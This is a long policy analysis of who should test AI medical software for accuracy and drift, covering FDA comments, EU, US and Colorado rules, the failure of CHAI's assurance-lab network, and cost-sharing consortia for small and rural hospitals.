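In 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency received more than 100 comments, and that commenters disagreed sharply over who should do the work.

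The American Hospital Association wrote to the agency on 1 December 2025 that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It asked for standards specifying which performance measures vendors should use, which results should trigger closer evaluation and what vendors should report to users. The association argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in systems whose workings they cannot see. It added that rural, critical access and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for continuing measurement, and that this is why many of them have not adopted AI. It also asked federal agencies to develop training, technical help and possibly grants for such hospitals.

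One of the association's proposals would address drift by adding fields to the form that manufacturers already have to use to report adverse events to the FDA. The new fields would cover the algorithm's stability and any differences between its training data and the patients the algorithm is now used on. The form has categories only for malfunction, injury and death, and a model that slowly becomes less accurate may fit none of them.

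But the association also wants the FDA to exempt administrative tools and clinical decision support from the new standards. Federal law already excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device if a clinician independently reviews the software's recommendation. The proposed exemption could cover a sepsis score in the electronic record, depending on how regulators classify it. The vendor standards would then not apply to the kind of product with the best-documented failure. The association argues that hospitals often build such tools for a particular problem and may use them for only about six months. This is true of some in-house software, but not of a commercial model used at hundreds of hospitals.

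The American College of Surgeons also supported monitoring but wanted vendors, not surgeons or other clinicians, to do it. Device makers opposed new universal requirements. AdvaMed, a trade group, said existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for checking devices after sale. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may need no monitoring after launch. This is the industry's weakest argument, because even a locked model can drift. The industry has a stronger argument that one monitoring rule would not suit every device, and the hospital association also wants requirements to depend on risk.

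Patients asked for measurements that a developer could not easily make. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a faulty device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI influences their care and when a developer updates the model. A hospital could count the extra appointments that follow a false alarm, but the developer would see only the alert.

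### Developer or deployer?

The best argument for putting the duty on developers is that they can spread the cost. A developer can write the data queries and monitoring code once and use them for every customer. If monitoring cost $2 million a year and the developer's customers had 20 million admissions between them, it would cost 10 cents per admission at every hospital. A hospital with 1,000 admissions that paid for its own $100,000 test would spend $100 per admission.

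Hospitals would still pay for the tests. The American Hospital Association notes that developers have often passed FDA application fees on to customers through higher prices. The arrangement would help small hospitals only if the developer charged all hospitals similar rates. If the law required a full test at each site and the developer charged each site what its test cost, small hospitals would be no better off, and the developer might stop selling to them.

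One argument for giving deployers the duty to test is that only they have the full charts and know whether anyone responded to an alert. Youssef and colleagues therefore want every site to validate its own models repeatedly. The American Medical Informatics Association (2025), a professional body for people who work with health data, told the FDA that hospitals' governance committees of clinicians, data specialists and technical experts have a critical role in oversight. But it also supports pooling results across institutions.

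Developers who test their own products also have a conflict of interest. They can choose how to define the outcome, which threshold to use and which hospitals take part. The dispute over Epic's first sepsis model showed that all of these choices affect the result.

Supporters of a developer duty can reply that a regulator could fix the definitions in advance and require developers to publish the results for every site. Deployers also have conflicts of interest. The executive responsible for a hospital's testing may also have bought the software, and Stanford's artery project showed that a hospital can earn money from false alarms. Supporters of a deployer duty can answer that, even with fixed definitions, the developer would not know whether the night nurse has time to respond.

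Each side is right about different parts of the work, so the duty could be divided. The developer could supply a silent mode, the code for extracting scores, results from hospitals of different types and notice of every significant update. The deployer could check the data feed, set the threshold and record what staff do about alerts. The surveys weakly support this division, since Epic's customers test at a higher rate and this may be partly because Epic makes testing easier. Someone would still have to read the charts, and a hospital with no clinician to spare would need outside help.

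### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the US health system or Colorado requires deployers to measure a model's accuracy on their own populations.

| Law | What deployers must do | Relief for small deployers | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Follow instructions, provide trained human oversight, monitor use | Adjusted penalty caps for smaller companies | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
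| US non-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | Make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race, and reduce the risk of discrimination | Size and resources affect what is reasonable | May 2025 |
| US health IT transparency rule | Nothing; the duty to disclose fell on developers | Not applicable | January 2025, now being withdrawn |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, offer correction and human review | None, but most health care is exempt | 1 January 2027 |

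The EU's AI Act divides duties between developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the systems' operation. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The monitoring duty refers to the provider's instructions, so a provider could in effect make a local test compulsory by including it in them.

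These duties are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and education. AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A system in the first group already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also relaxed the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems keep their stricter duties on competence and training.

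The Omnibus extended some relief for small and medium-sized firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Most of the relief, such as shorter technical documents and lighter quality management, will help small developers more than small deployers. Priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out systems under a regulator's supervision, is also most useful to developers. A council or a public hospital may not count as a company.

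Another amendment could make local tests easier, though it does not oblige anyone to look for bias. It widens the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. That basis previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. Anyone who relies on it must show that using the data is strictly necessary, consider less sensitive or synthetic data first, and delete the sensitive data promptly.

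In the United States, the closest thing to a testing duty in health care comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by providers that receive federal money. A 2024 rule requires these providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that the tools discriminate. The health department said at the time that it would expect less of a small provider than of a large hospital with an IT department. Gulamali and colleagues listed the rule among current federal protections in October 2025, but warned that enforcement might change with the administration.

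A hospital could meet the first part of this duty by asking the developer for a list of inputs, but that would not be enough to find every difference in accuracy. The intensive-care models that Singh and colleagues tested did not use race as an input, yet they missed different shares of deaths in the two racial groups.

In 2023 the federal government adopted a transparency rule that required disclosures, often called model cards, from developers of certified record software. It proposed removing them in December 2025. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and that the proposal also covered the developers' risk-management duties. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut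 $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, except for some amendments that start on 1 January 2027.

Even if the officials are right that few doctors ever read a model card, a buyer could use one before signing a contract to check whether the developer had tested the model on patients like the buyer's. Large health systems can still demand this information when they negotiate. A hospital with 25 beds has less bargaining power, so it probably loses more from the repeal.

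### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado came closest to a general duty for deployers to assess their systems. Its 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of care and required a risk-management programme and impact assessments. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees would have been exempt from some or all of these duties. Tech Jack Solutions says the exemption covered the act's obligations generally, while the Colorado General Assembly's 2025 bill summary, *SB25-318*, refers to an exemption from specified disclosure requirements. The difference no longer matters because the state replaced the act before it took effect.

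According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Senate Bill 26-189 replaces all three main requirements with notices and a limited set of consumer rights. The new law has no exemption for small deployers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* notes. A credit union with a dozen employees must therefore tell applicants that it uses an automated system, explain a refusal within 30 days and keep records for three years, but it does not have to find out how often the system is wrong. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the credit union must offer as far as is commercially reasonable.

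Human reviews could still produce some evidence on accuracy, because each one compares the system's output with a person's judgement. But the reviews would cover only people who complained about a decision that went against them. They could reveal faults in the system but not its error rate, and they would miss people whom the system wrongly approved.

The law will do little to help hospitals. It exempts health providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA from most of its provisions, except in employment decisions, and it exempts medical devices under FDA oversight. Covered providers must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must explain AI's role if they use it to decide who gets financial assistance. The exemption does not list the section that divides fault for discrimination, so that section appears to apply to hospitals too.

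Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, give instructions for monitoring it, and notify them of updates likely to affect its performance. This information resembles what federal officials are removing from health software, but because of the health exemptions, it will mostly reach lenders, landlords, employers and schools.

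Enforcement may be light at first. The state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt, as quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber still wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties apply, and complains that the state has not estimated what compliance will cost. The legislature assumed that enforcement would take an extra four-tenths of one employee's time and provided $46,190 for the first year.

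### Should support come before the duty to test?

Gulamali and colleagues argue that requiring local validation now would shut under-resourced providers out of AI, because they could not carry out the tests, and would widen the gap between them and richer hospitals. If governments first built up these providers' capacity, the providers could both test AI and use it. The researchers think providers in general should bear complex duties only after significant investment in hub-and-spoke networks, in which expert centres help less equipped organisations.

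Whether small providers could comply with a duty to test depends on what the law required. Among critical access hospitals with predictive AI, 59% report testing all or most of their models for accuracy, so many can already do something they regard as a test. If the law required them to measure a sepsis model's sensitivity to within 5 points, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need nearly five years to collect enough cases. Far more small providers could comply with a rule that required them to check the data feed and review about 130 charts.

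A provider that cannot run a local test could still use AI if the law accepted a substitute. Regulators could let a small hospital rely on results from similar hospitals if it checked its own data and alert threshold. This would be less reliable than a full local test, but better than what many hospitals do now.

The case for banning untested models also depends on how good they are. Suppose a good model would prevent four serious harms a year at a small hospital, and a bad one would cause one. If the hospital cannot tell them apart, a ban does more good than harm only if over 80% of the models on sale are bad. If a bad model instead caused four harms and a good one prevented one, the threshold would be 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones for most products. The paper's warning is most convincing for tools with large benefits and modest risks.

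Gulamali and colleagues cite the adoption of electronic health records as evidence that support works. In 2009, Congress approved payments to providers that adopted them, and in 2010 the government set up regional centres to help lagging practices. By 2014, 89% of the practices that worked with a centre had at least partly adopted records, compared with 58% of the others. By 2017, 93% of small rural hospitals had certified systems, compared with 99% of large hospitals. Practices chose whether to work with a centre, so those that did may already have been keener to adopt records. Still, the small gap between hospitals in 2017 suggests that payments and practical help together can reach most small providers.

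This history is weaker support for putting capacity first. The centres helped practices meet a federal standard, called meaningful use, that Congress had tied to money, so the standard, the payments and the support came more or less together. The paper's other example, telehealth, grew from 25.1% of physicians' practices in 2018 to 74.4% in 2022, but the pandemic began in between and Medicare broadened its payments. Both examples also measure adoption rather than testing. A practice that installs electronic records or video calls can use them at once, while a hospital that tests a model may learn only that it should stop using the model. Without some duty or payment, a hospital could accept help with adopting AI and skip the testing.

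The paper comes from the Health AI Partnership, which runs a pilot of such a network and wants public money to expand the approach. Its co-authors include people from Epic, several law firms and large health systems. They know what it takes to put AI into use, but some of their organisations could also benefit from public spending on AI support.

A strict testing mandate has become less likely since October 2025. Colorado has dropped impact assessments, the EU has postponed its high-risk duties and the US government is withdrawing model cards. None of these changes gives a small hospital an analyst or more data. About a fifth of US hospitals already use predictive AI without reporting that they have tested most of it, and they would continue to do so while they waited for support.

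Lawmakers could instead phase in a duty, starting with developers and large health systems. Small deployers could begin with the data check and take on more as help became available. Headcount would be a poor way to define "small". A 25-bed hospital open day and night probably has more than 50 employees, so Colorado's old exemption would not have covered it. An online lender with ten employees would have qualified, even if its software decided thousands of loan applications a year.

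## Why did the plan for a national network of health AI assurance labs fail?

The best-known American plan to help hospitals that cannot test AI themselves was a national network of assurance labs, independent bodies that test AI systems for others and report the results. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups, spoke of about 30 labs. It dropped the plan in early 2025, before certifying any.

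### What the labs would have done

Nigam Shah of Stanford, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic, Suchi Saria and colleagues proposed the network in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), which the medical journal JAMA first published online in December 2023. They argued that medicine had plenty of guidance on evaluating AI but no public, nationwide way of applying it. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance Networks* reports that they cited more than 200 existing recommendations for describing a model and its data. Studies used such different criteria that readers could hardly compare algorithms. The labs would also have covered unregulated software, such as billing and scheduling tools.

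A lab could offer several levels of testing. The most basic would measure a model's accuracy and bias for one use, and a fuller test would break the results down by patient group. The most demanding would study how staff worked with the software and simulate what would happen if they acted on its output, given the hospital's policies and staffing levels. The labs would also monitor models after launch and could help developers fix faults. The results would go into a national registry that anyone could read.

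The proposal considered alternatives including government-run labs, commercial labs and a lab in each locality. Halamka and Cerrato explain in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* that requiring every provider to build its own lab would put smaller hospital systems at a disadvantage. They thought labs run by large AI developers would be ethically unsatisfactory. The JAMA paper recommended starting with a few labs that would try different approaches.

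In March 2024 CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said he expected about 30 labs to be set up that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He compared the registry to Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products for shoppers. Each lab would hold patient records from its own part of the country, so a developer that wanted to sell to hospitals in the rural South could test its model on records from there. The labs would use past records, which Anderson said would cost less than running clinical trials at several hospitals.

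Rural providers would benefit mainly by reading evaluation results that others had paid for. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* promised that evaluations would be publicly available and listed rural clinics without in-house experts among those the labs could help. Anderson added that a small rural system could become a lab itself, and that CHAI would offer toolkits for tuning and monitoring models locally.

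The labs would have complemented local validation. A rural hospital would still have had to check its own data feed and set its own alert threshold. But if a regional lab had published a poor result for a sepsis model, the hospital could have rejected the model without reviewing any patient charts.

### Objections and open questions in 2024

Opposition began within days of CHAI's relaunch as a non-profit in March 2024. Halamka, who chaired its board, expected major universities to host the labs, and start-ups pointed out that universities develop AI too. Reader (2024) reported in Politico that Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said several of the organisations lined up to review products ran their own AI incubators, whose products could compete directly with those under review. Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California San Diego, preferred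 government-regulated trials at many hospitals to assurance labs, and thought that models need tuning wherever they are used.

Republicans in Congress took up the complaint about competitors. At a House hearing in May, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that some of CHAI's leaders worked for the Mayo Clinic, which by her count had more than 200 AI deployments. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, replied that neither organisation worked for the other. But two officials from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members until July. That month Grogan and Lopez (2024), who founded a lobby group called the AI Healthcare Working Group, asked the Justice Department to examine the labs as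 a possible threat to competition.

By October, CHAI had drafted rules for certifying labs, based on ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories (CHAI, 2024). The draft required labs to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and to protect their intellectual property, but it did not settle who would pay. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes a summit in Las Vegas that month where about 80 people from member organisations discussed that question.

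People discussing who should pay for the labs' tests agreed most easily about products heading for FDA review, where the developer would want the test and so would pay for it. They were less sure about tests that a hospital wants before buying a product. A doctor from a large academic centre thought the hospital should pay, since hospitals already bear the cost of trying products out. Others wanted the developer to contribute because it makes the money. But a developer that pays may expect approval in return, and it would probably recover the cost through its prices. One suggestion was to split the cost and increase the developer's share over time. It was also unclear whether Duke, Mayo or Stanford would pay a lab to test models they had built for their own patients.

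The participants also saw the variety of products as a difficulty. One compared it to the range from a microwave to a boat to an aeroplane. A lab needs deep knowledge of a product to test it well, but a lab that specialised in one kind of imaging software would probably not find enough customers. If such a lab cost $1 million a year to run and charged $25,000 a test, it would need 40 tests a year to break even, and 30 such labs would need 1,200.

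Everyone at the summit wanted rural hospitals to have access to safe AI, but nobody had worked out how those hospitals would get the test results. It was unclear whether the registry would charge a fee. One participant proposed that ten rich health systems do the first round of testing and report to the rest of the country, which would help rural hospitals only if the patients were similar. Another wanted large systems to help small clinics monitor their models. While members debated these questions, Anderson told reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

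Federal support was just as vague. In September 2024 the deputy secretary of HHS announced that the Biden administration would launch a national network of labs, but Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant. After the November election, four House Republicans asked HHS to withdraw its support for CHAI's model. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reports that they objected especially to labs that would charge fees and consist of companies that compete with one another.

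### From labs to "assurance resource providers"

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* gives the fullest account of the plan's collapse. Anderson told the outlet that the idea collapsed early in President Trump's second term, after several conversations with hospitals. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told him it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI decided to focus on helping hospitals manage the AI they already had.

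CHAI did not announce the change for about six months. In late May 2025, it certified its first partner, BeeKeeperAI, and in June it named four more companies. Most of them sell software that hospitals use to track their AI tools. CHAI called them assurance resource providers and described the difference from labs as one of "naming conventions". Anderson told members in June that the labs were "not dead", but he later called the idea a misstep. The public was confused, and as late as October 2025, *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*, in Becker's Hospital Review, credited CHAI with establishing two assurance labs.

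The new rules gave developers more control than the old plan had. Under the *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025), the customer, usually the developer, specifies the test data and approves what the performance report will measure. Publication is optional, and CHAI itself sees a result only if the customer agrees in writing.

The handbook does forbid withholding adverse data or tying payment to a good result, and it requires a company that both supplies data and sells AI to keep the two businesses apart. A provider that issues validation reports must use CHAI's own testing methods where they exist, as they do for sepsis. This could prevent disputes over definitions like the one about Epic's first sepsis model. But the penalties are mild. A first violation brings a written warning, a second three months off the list, and a third removal with a chance to reapply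 after a year.

Even this programme did not last long. In February 2026, CHAI asked the companies to stop describing themselves as certified, and it now has a broader Partner Program of firms that supply data, software and testing. Since then it has published guides to AI governance and, in October 2026, a set of common checks for hospitals considering a new product. CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) puts its core staff at fewer than ten.

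### The attack by O'Neill and Makary

In October 2025, HHS deputy secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary attacked CHAI in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused the Biden administration of handing a regulator's duties to a private group that large technology companies and hospital systems had built, perhaps to undercut new competitors. They wrote that HHS would not let CHAI or any other private body act as a regulator with implicit government backing, and would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called CHAI a cartel.

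The article wrongly claimed that HHS had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups. CHAI never had that power, and no law required anyone to use its labs. The complaint about government officials on the board of an industry group was better founded, though they had left more than a year earlier. O'Neill also told Politico that start-ups felt they had to join. He was milder at an event in December. Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI* reports that he said companies had a right to team up but should know they could talk to the government directly, without paying dues.

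Anderson gave CHAI's answer in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. He said that CHAI informs regulators but does not regulate, and that membership is voluntary. About 700 of its 3,000 members were start-ups, which joined to learn what their customers wanted. Each company had one seat in a working group, so start-ups could outvote the technology giants. CHAI's model cards, which summarise how a developer built and tested a product, did not require developers to reveal trade secrets. He argued that hospitals need this information because they and their doctors, rather than the vendor, are ultimately liable.

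This is a better answer to the charge that CHAI excluded start-ups than to the charge that large companies had more influence. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other founding partners had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors, and ordinary start-ups did not. Microsoft and Amazon left after the article appeared, but Anderson said that no health systems left.

### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

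Anderson blames weak demand. He said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want tests before purchase, but found that they wanted monitoring after launch. He had reason to prefer this explanation, since it presents the change as a response to members rather than a failure to deliver. CHAI has not published a survey or a count of requests to support it.

But other evidence points the same way. In the 2024 hospital survey, monitoring after launch was less common than testing for accuracy. And when BeeKeeperAI opened in May 2025, it had no models to test and none in the pipeline. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* that many start-ups were not ready. Others had begun selling and feared that another validation "could create waves", so their customers were apparently buying without one.

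Small hospitals may have had a use for the tests even though demand from paying customers was weak. The hospital in Anderson's story was rich enough to test products itself. A critical access hospital might have valued a public report card far more but could not have paid much for one.

This made the labs hard to fund. Small hospitals needed public results, which others could use without paying for them. Developers will pay for tests, but most will want to control whether bad results are published. That may be why CHAI, which promised public results in 2024, made publication optional in 2025, although it has not given this reason. A government or foundation could have paid for public tests, but the founding health systems' pledges of $1.25 million would have covered little of the cost of 30 labs. The summit is good evidence that CHAI still had no agreed source of income ten months after the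 JAMA paper. Lack of funding is a well-supported but unproven cause of the plan's failure, because there is no record of a particular lab that closed or failed to open for lack of money.

The likely hosts of the labs had real conflicts of interest because they built and sold AI, and so did Halamka, who chaired CHAI while running the Mayo Clinic's own data and AI platform. There is no evidence that a lab ever treated a competitor unfairly, because the network never tested anything. The critics had interests too, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that would have faced the tests. The conflicts probably hurt the plan by giving opponents a good argument and making developers reluctant to hand over their models. *Misaligned by design*, a proposal for Nordic primary care, keeps the idea of regional labs but would have public medicines agencies and similar bodies host them.

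Intellectual property is the weakest explanation. Both companies and health systems at the summit worried about exposing their work to a lab inside a rival institution. BeeKeeperAI's software largely removes that risk by hiding the patient records from the developer and the inside of the model from the hospital. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, developers should have been waiting to use the software, but at least at first they were not.

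The October 2025 article cannot have caused the plan to fail, because CHAI had given up the labs months before. Politics may still have contributed earlier. In January 2025, the outgoing administration's plan for AI in health suggested that HHS might use regulation to encourage public-private testing. Such a rule could have created the customers that CHAI lacked, but the change of government made it very unlikely. Anderson dates the collapse to the same weeks as the change of government, which fits this explanation. But he also says that CHAI was then having friendly meetings with the new administration, and he attended a White House event as late as July. There is much stronger evidence that politics prevents a federally funded revival of the labs.

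CHAI's own management was probably a cause too. An executive who had worked closely with the group told Fierce Healthcare anonymously that CHAI rushed to define products before its members had agreed on a goal. The record supports this, since the JAMA paper recommended a few experimental labs and three months later CHAI was promising 30 within the year. By starting with a few, CHAI could have found out cheaply whether anyone would pay.

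### What exists instead

The replacements differ from the original plan in who pays for them and who can learn from them.

| Scheme | Who pays | Whose patients are in the data | What a small hospital can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's planned labs | Never settled | Patients from each lab's region | Public report cards |
| BeeKeeperAI | Developer | Patients of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta | Results that the developer chooses to publish |
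| American Heart Association lab | Developer | Patients in the records of Dandelion Health, a data company | Results that developers announce |
| Joint Commission certification | The hospital bears the cost of meeting the standards | None, because it does not test products | The names of certified organisations |

BeeKeeperAI comes closest to CHAI's original idea. A developer with a model for chronic heart failure describes the patients and data it needs. The medical schools at Mount Sinai and Morehouse select matching records and confirm that they meet the description. The model then runs in a secure environment that the schools control, and the software records which version of the model ran on which data. According to CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI*, the price depends on how many sites supply data and how many months the project lasts. Blum said a simple test could take a week.

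The two schools serve varied populations, and Morehouse is particularly interested in how poverty affects heart failure, but both are in large cities. A hospital in rural Montana could learn from their results that a model is bad, but not that it would work in Montana. The service cannot test a model on a buyer's own data, and the developer specifies the data, so it can leave out patients on whom the model might perform poorly. Mount Sinai's medical school is also an investor in BeeKeeperAI, as CHAI's listing discloses.

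The American Heart Association, a charity that also writes treatment guidelines, opened its lab in October 2025 with Dandelion Health. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* (2025) describes how it works. Dandelion removes names and other identifying details from patient records, then uses the records to test models that predict heart disease and related conditions. A panel of experts from large and small health systems reviews the findings. The lab also estimates what the model would save or cost a buyer, from the cost of the disease and the share of predictions that are right. It had a few models waiting when it opened, more than BeeKeeperAI had.

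Dandelion's most useful feature for a small hospital is a stand-in data set. Dandelion can choose patients from its records who resemble those of a hospital where the developer hopes to sell, and test the model on them. Like reweighting by patient mix, this cannot reproduce the hospital's testing habits or the faults in its data feed. The developer also has to request the extra analysis, and may not do so for a customer with 25 beds.

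The lab's findings can reach the public through the company that sells the product. In July 2026, Ultromics (2026), a British company, used data from the lab to announce that its software could identify patients with a common type of heart failure up to nine months earlier than standard care. "Up to" gives the best case, and a buyer would also need to know the typical gain and the number of false alarms. A larger problem is that developers have little reason to announce bad results. If ten developers tested similar models and only the six with good results announced them, a hospital would not learn about the other four.

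Accreditation bodies examine the hospital instead of the product. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, partnered with CHAI in June 2025 to write guidance and design a certificate. They issued their first guidance in September, calling for policies on local validation and monitoring, and the certificate followed in June 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) explains that the certificate covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training, but does not evaluate individual AI products. URAC, another accreditation body, and the Consumer Technology Association announced their own certification programmes in the second half of 2025, for developers as well as providers.

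The Joint Commission's certificate is voluntary, and critical access hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large network in New Jersey, was the first organisation to earn it, in July 2026. That is unsurprising, because a network of that size can spread the cost of committees and monitoring over many hospitals. Other hospitals can learn from the certificate that the network has a process for checking AI, but not which products passed. A small hospital could use the standards as a list of what to set up, but would still need someone to extract the scores and read the charts.

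## Can small deployers share the work through consortia and support centres?

Small hospitals that cannot each employ someone to test AI could form an evaluation consortium, a group of deployers that share the data, methods, staff or cost of testing. Most existing groups share only one or two of these, and each solves a different problem.

Sharing data helps with the shortage of cases. Ten hospitals that each see 50 sepsis patients a year see 500 between them, enough to measure a model's average sensitivity to within about 3.5 percentage points. Sensitivity at any one hospital may still differ from this average, although partial pooling can combine the average with the hospital's own result.

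Small deployers that share methods don't each have to design their own test. For example, a group can agree on one definition of sepsis and write one query for each record system. The Iowa Primary Care Association, which supports community health centres, told CHAI that its members had not known where to start with AI and that the association lacked the capacity to track every development itself. It now passes CHAI's material on to its members. Gulamali and colleagues note that companies and universities give away software that calculates sensitivity and similar measures from local data. Someone at the clinic still has to run the software and supply the labels.

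Sharing staff would fill that gap. Mark Sendak of Duke told Healthcare Dive that many safety-net providers, which treat mainly poor or uninsured patients, have no data scientists. He said hiring one probably makes no sense for some of them, because the salary is high and the work brings in no revenue. An analyst who works 1,800 hours a year could do about 15 audits as long as Stanford's, which covered a single setting. If the analyst cost $150,000 a year, each audit would cost about $10,000. Clinics with messier records than Stanford's would get fewer audits for the money.

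Buying as a group can lower prices, but it may help more with contract terms. A group of 50 clinics can insist on a silent mode, the right to export scores and permission to publish results, which a single clinic might not get. Some groups also screen suppliers. A federally funded network run by Mass League, the Massachusetts community health centres' association, lists AI vendors whose products several of the state's centres already use. The list saves a clinic some searching, but use by other centres does not show that a product is accurate.

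A common record system makes all of this easier, because a query written for one member can work for the others. OCHIN, a non-profit that supplies record systems and other technology to clinics, is well placed to support such sharing. Stoll (2025) reports in *AI in Safety Net Facilities* that it has more than 300 independent member organisations with over 10.5 million active patients.

### How much sharing would save

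Suppose a full test costs $100,000 and a group can do 70% of the work once for all its members. With 50 members, the shared part costs each of them $1,400. Each member also pays $30,000 for the work that can't be shared, such as reading charts and studying the workflow, for a total of $31,400. The table also shows the cost if only 40% of the work can be shared.

| Members | Cost per member, 70% shared | Cost per member, 40% shared |
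|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | $44,000 | $68,000 |
| 50 | $31,400 | $60,800 |
| 500 | $30,140 | $60,080 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few members. After that, a group saves more by cutting the cost of the local part of the test than by adding members. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year that paid $31,400 would spend about $31 per admission, which is still 12 times what a hospital with 40,000 admissions would spend per admission to do the whole test alone.

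The 70% is an assumption and may be optimistic, because the easiest tasks to share (calculating sample sizes, and processing and analysing the data) took only 55% of the hours in the Stanford audit.

The table also leaves out the cost of coordination. If 50 hospitals together spent $600,000 a year on staff, legal agreements and meetings, and each tested one model a year, the cost per member would rise to $43,400. Five neighbouring hospitals would each pay about the same before adding their own coordination costs, which would probably be much smaller. A small regional group could therefore cost each member about as much as a national one, provided its members use similar record systems.

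### The Health AI Partnership's pilot

The Health AI Partnership, a coalition that includes Duke Health and the Mayo Clinic, is testing a hub-and-spoke network called the Practice Network. It began in 2024 with philanthropic funding, and five organisations joined as spokes, the members that receive help. Four are federally qualified health centres, which receive federal funds to provide primary care in underserved areas, and the fifth is a community hospital.

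In *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI*, Stewart (2025) names the five sites and describes three of their projects. Health AI Partnership's *Beyond the Hype*, a notice for an online talk, covers the Minneapolis site. WakeMed's entry in the table was worked out by elimination from Gulamali and colleagues' list of tool types.

| Site | Chosen tool | What happened |
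|---|---|---|
| San Ysidro Health, California | AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease | Second attempt at AI, after the first failed |
| North Country HealthCare, Arizona | AI scribe, which drafts notes from consultations | Held back by weak internet and an ageing record system |
| Health Center of Southeast Texas | AI scribe | Rapid growth made the project harder |
| Community-University Health Care Center, Minneapolis | Predictive tool for running the clinic | Tool delayed, so staff worked on AI governance |
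| WakeMed, North Carolina | Product from its record supplier | No public account |

The hubs hold monthly sessions on good practice, an online series for safety-net organisations and office hours where a site can get individual help. Gulamali and colleagues say that hubs could also help spokes choose products, test them on local patients and monitor them.

Most of the sites' difficulties arose before any testing. San Ysidro wanted to screen patients during primary care visits, because about 12% of its patients have diabetes and only 47% get the recommended eye check. Sonia Tucker, a vice-president there, blamed the organisation rather than the vendor for the first failure. San Ysidro had to change its workplace culture, persuade its chief executive and set up governance before trying again. North Country, which runs 13 clinics across rural northern Arizona, has unreliable Wi-Fi and a record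 system that its supplier will stop supporting within a few years, and an expert in model calibration cannot do much about either.

The Minneapolis centre's experience is the closest thing to a published outcome. Its staff built a process for assessing, piloting and tracking AI tools while the planned tool was delayed. Two nurses who support the clinic's record system were due to present this work. A support network for small clinics will probably have to rely on people like them, who have other jobs.

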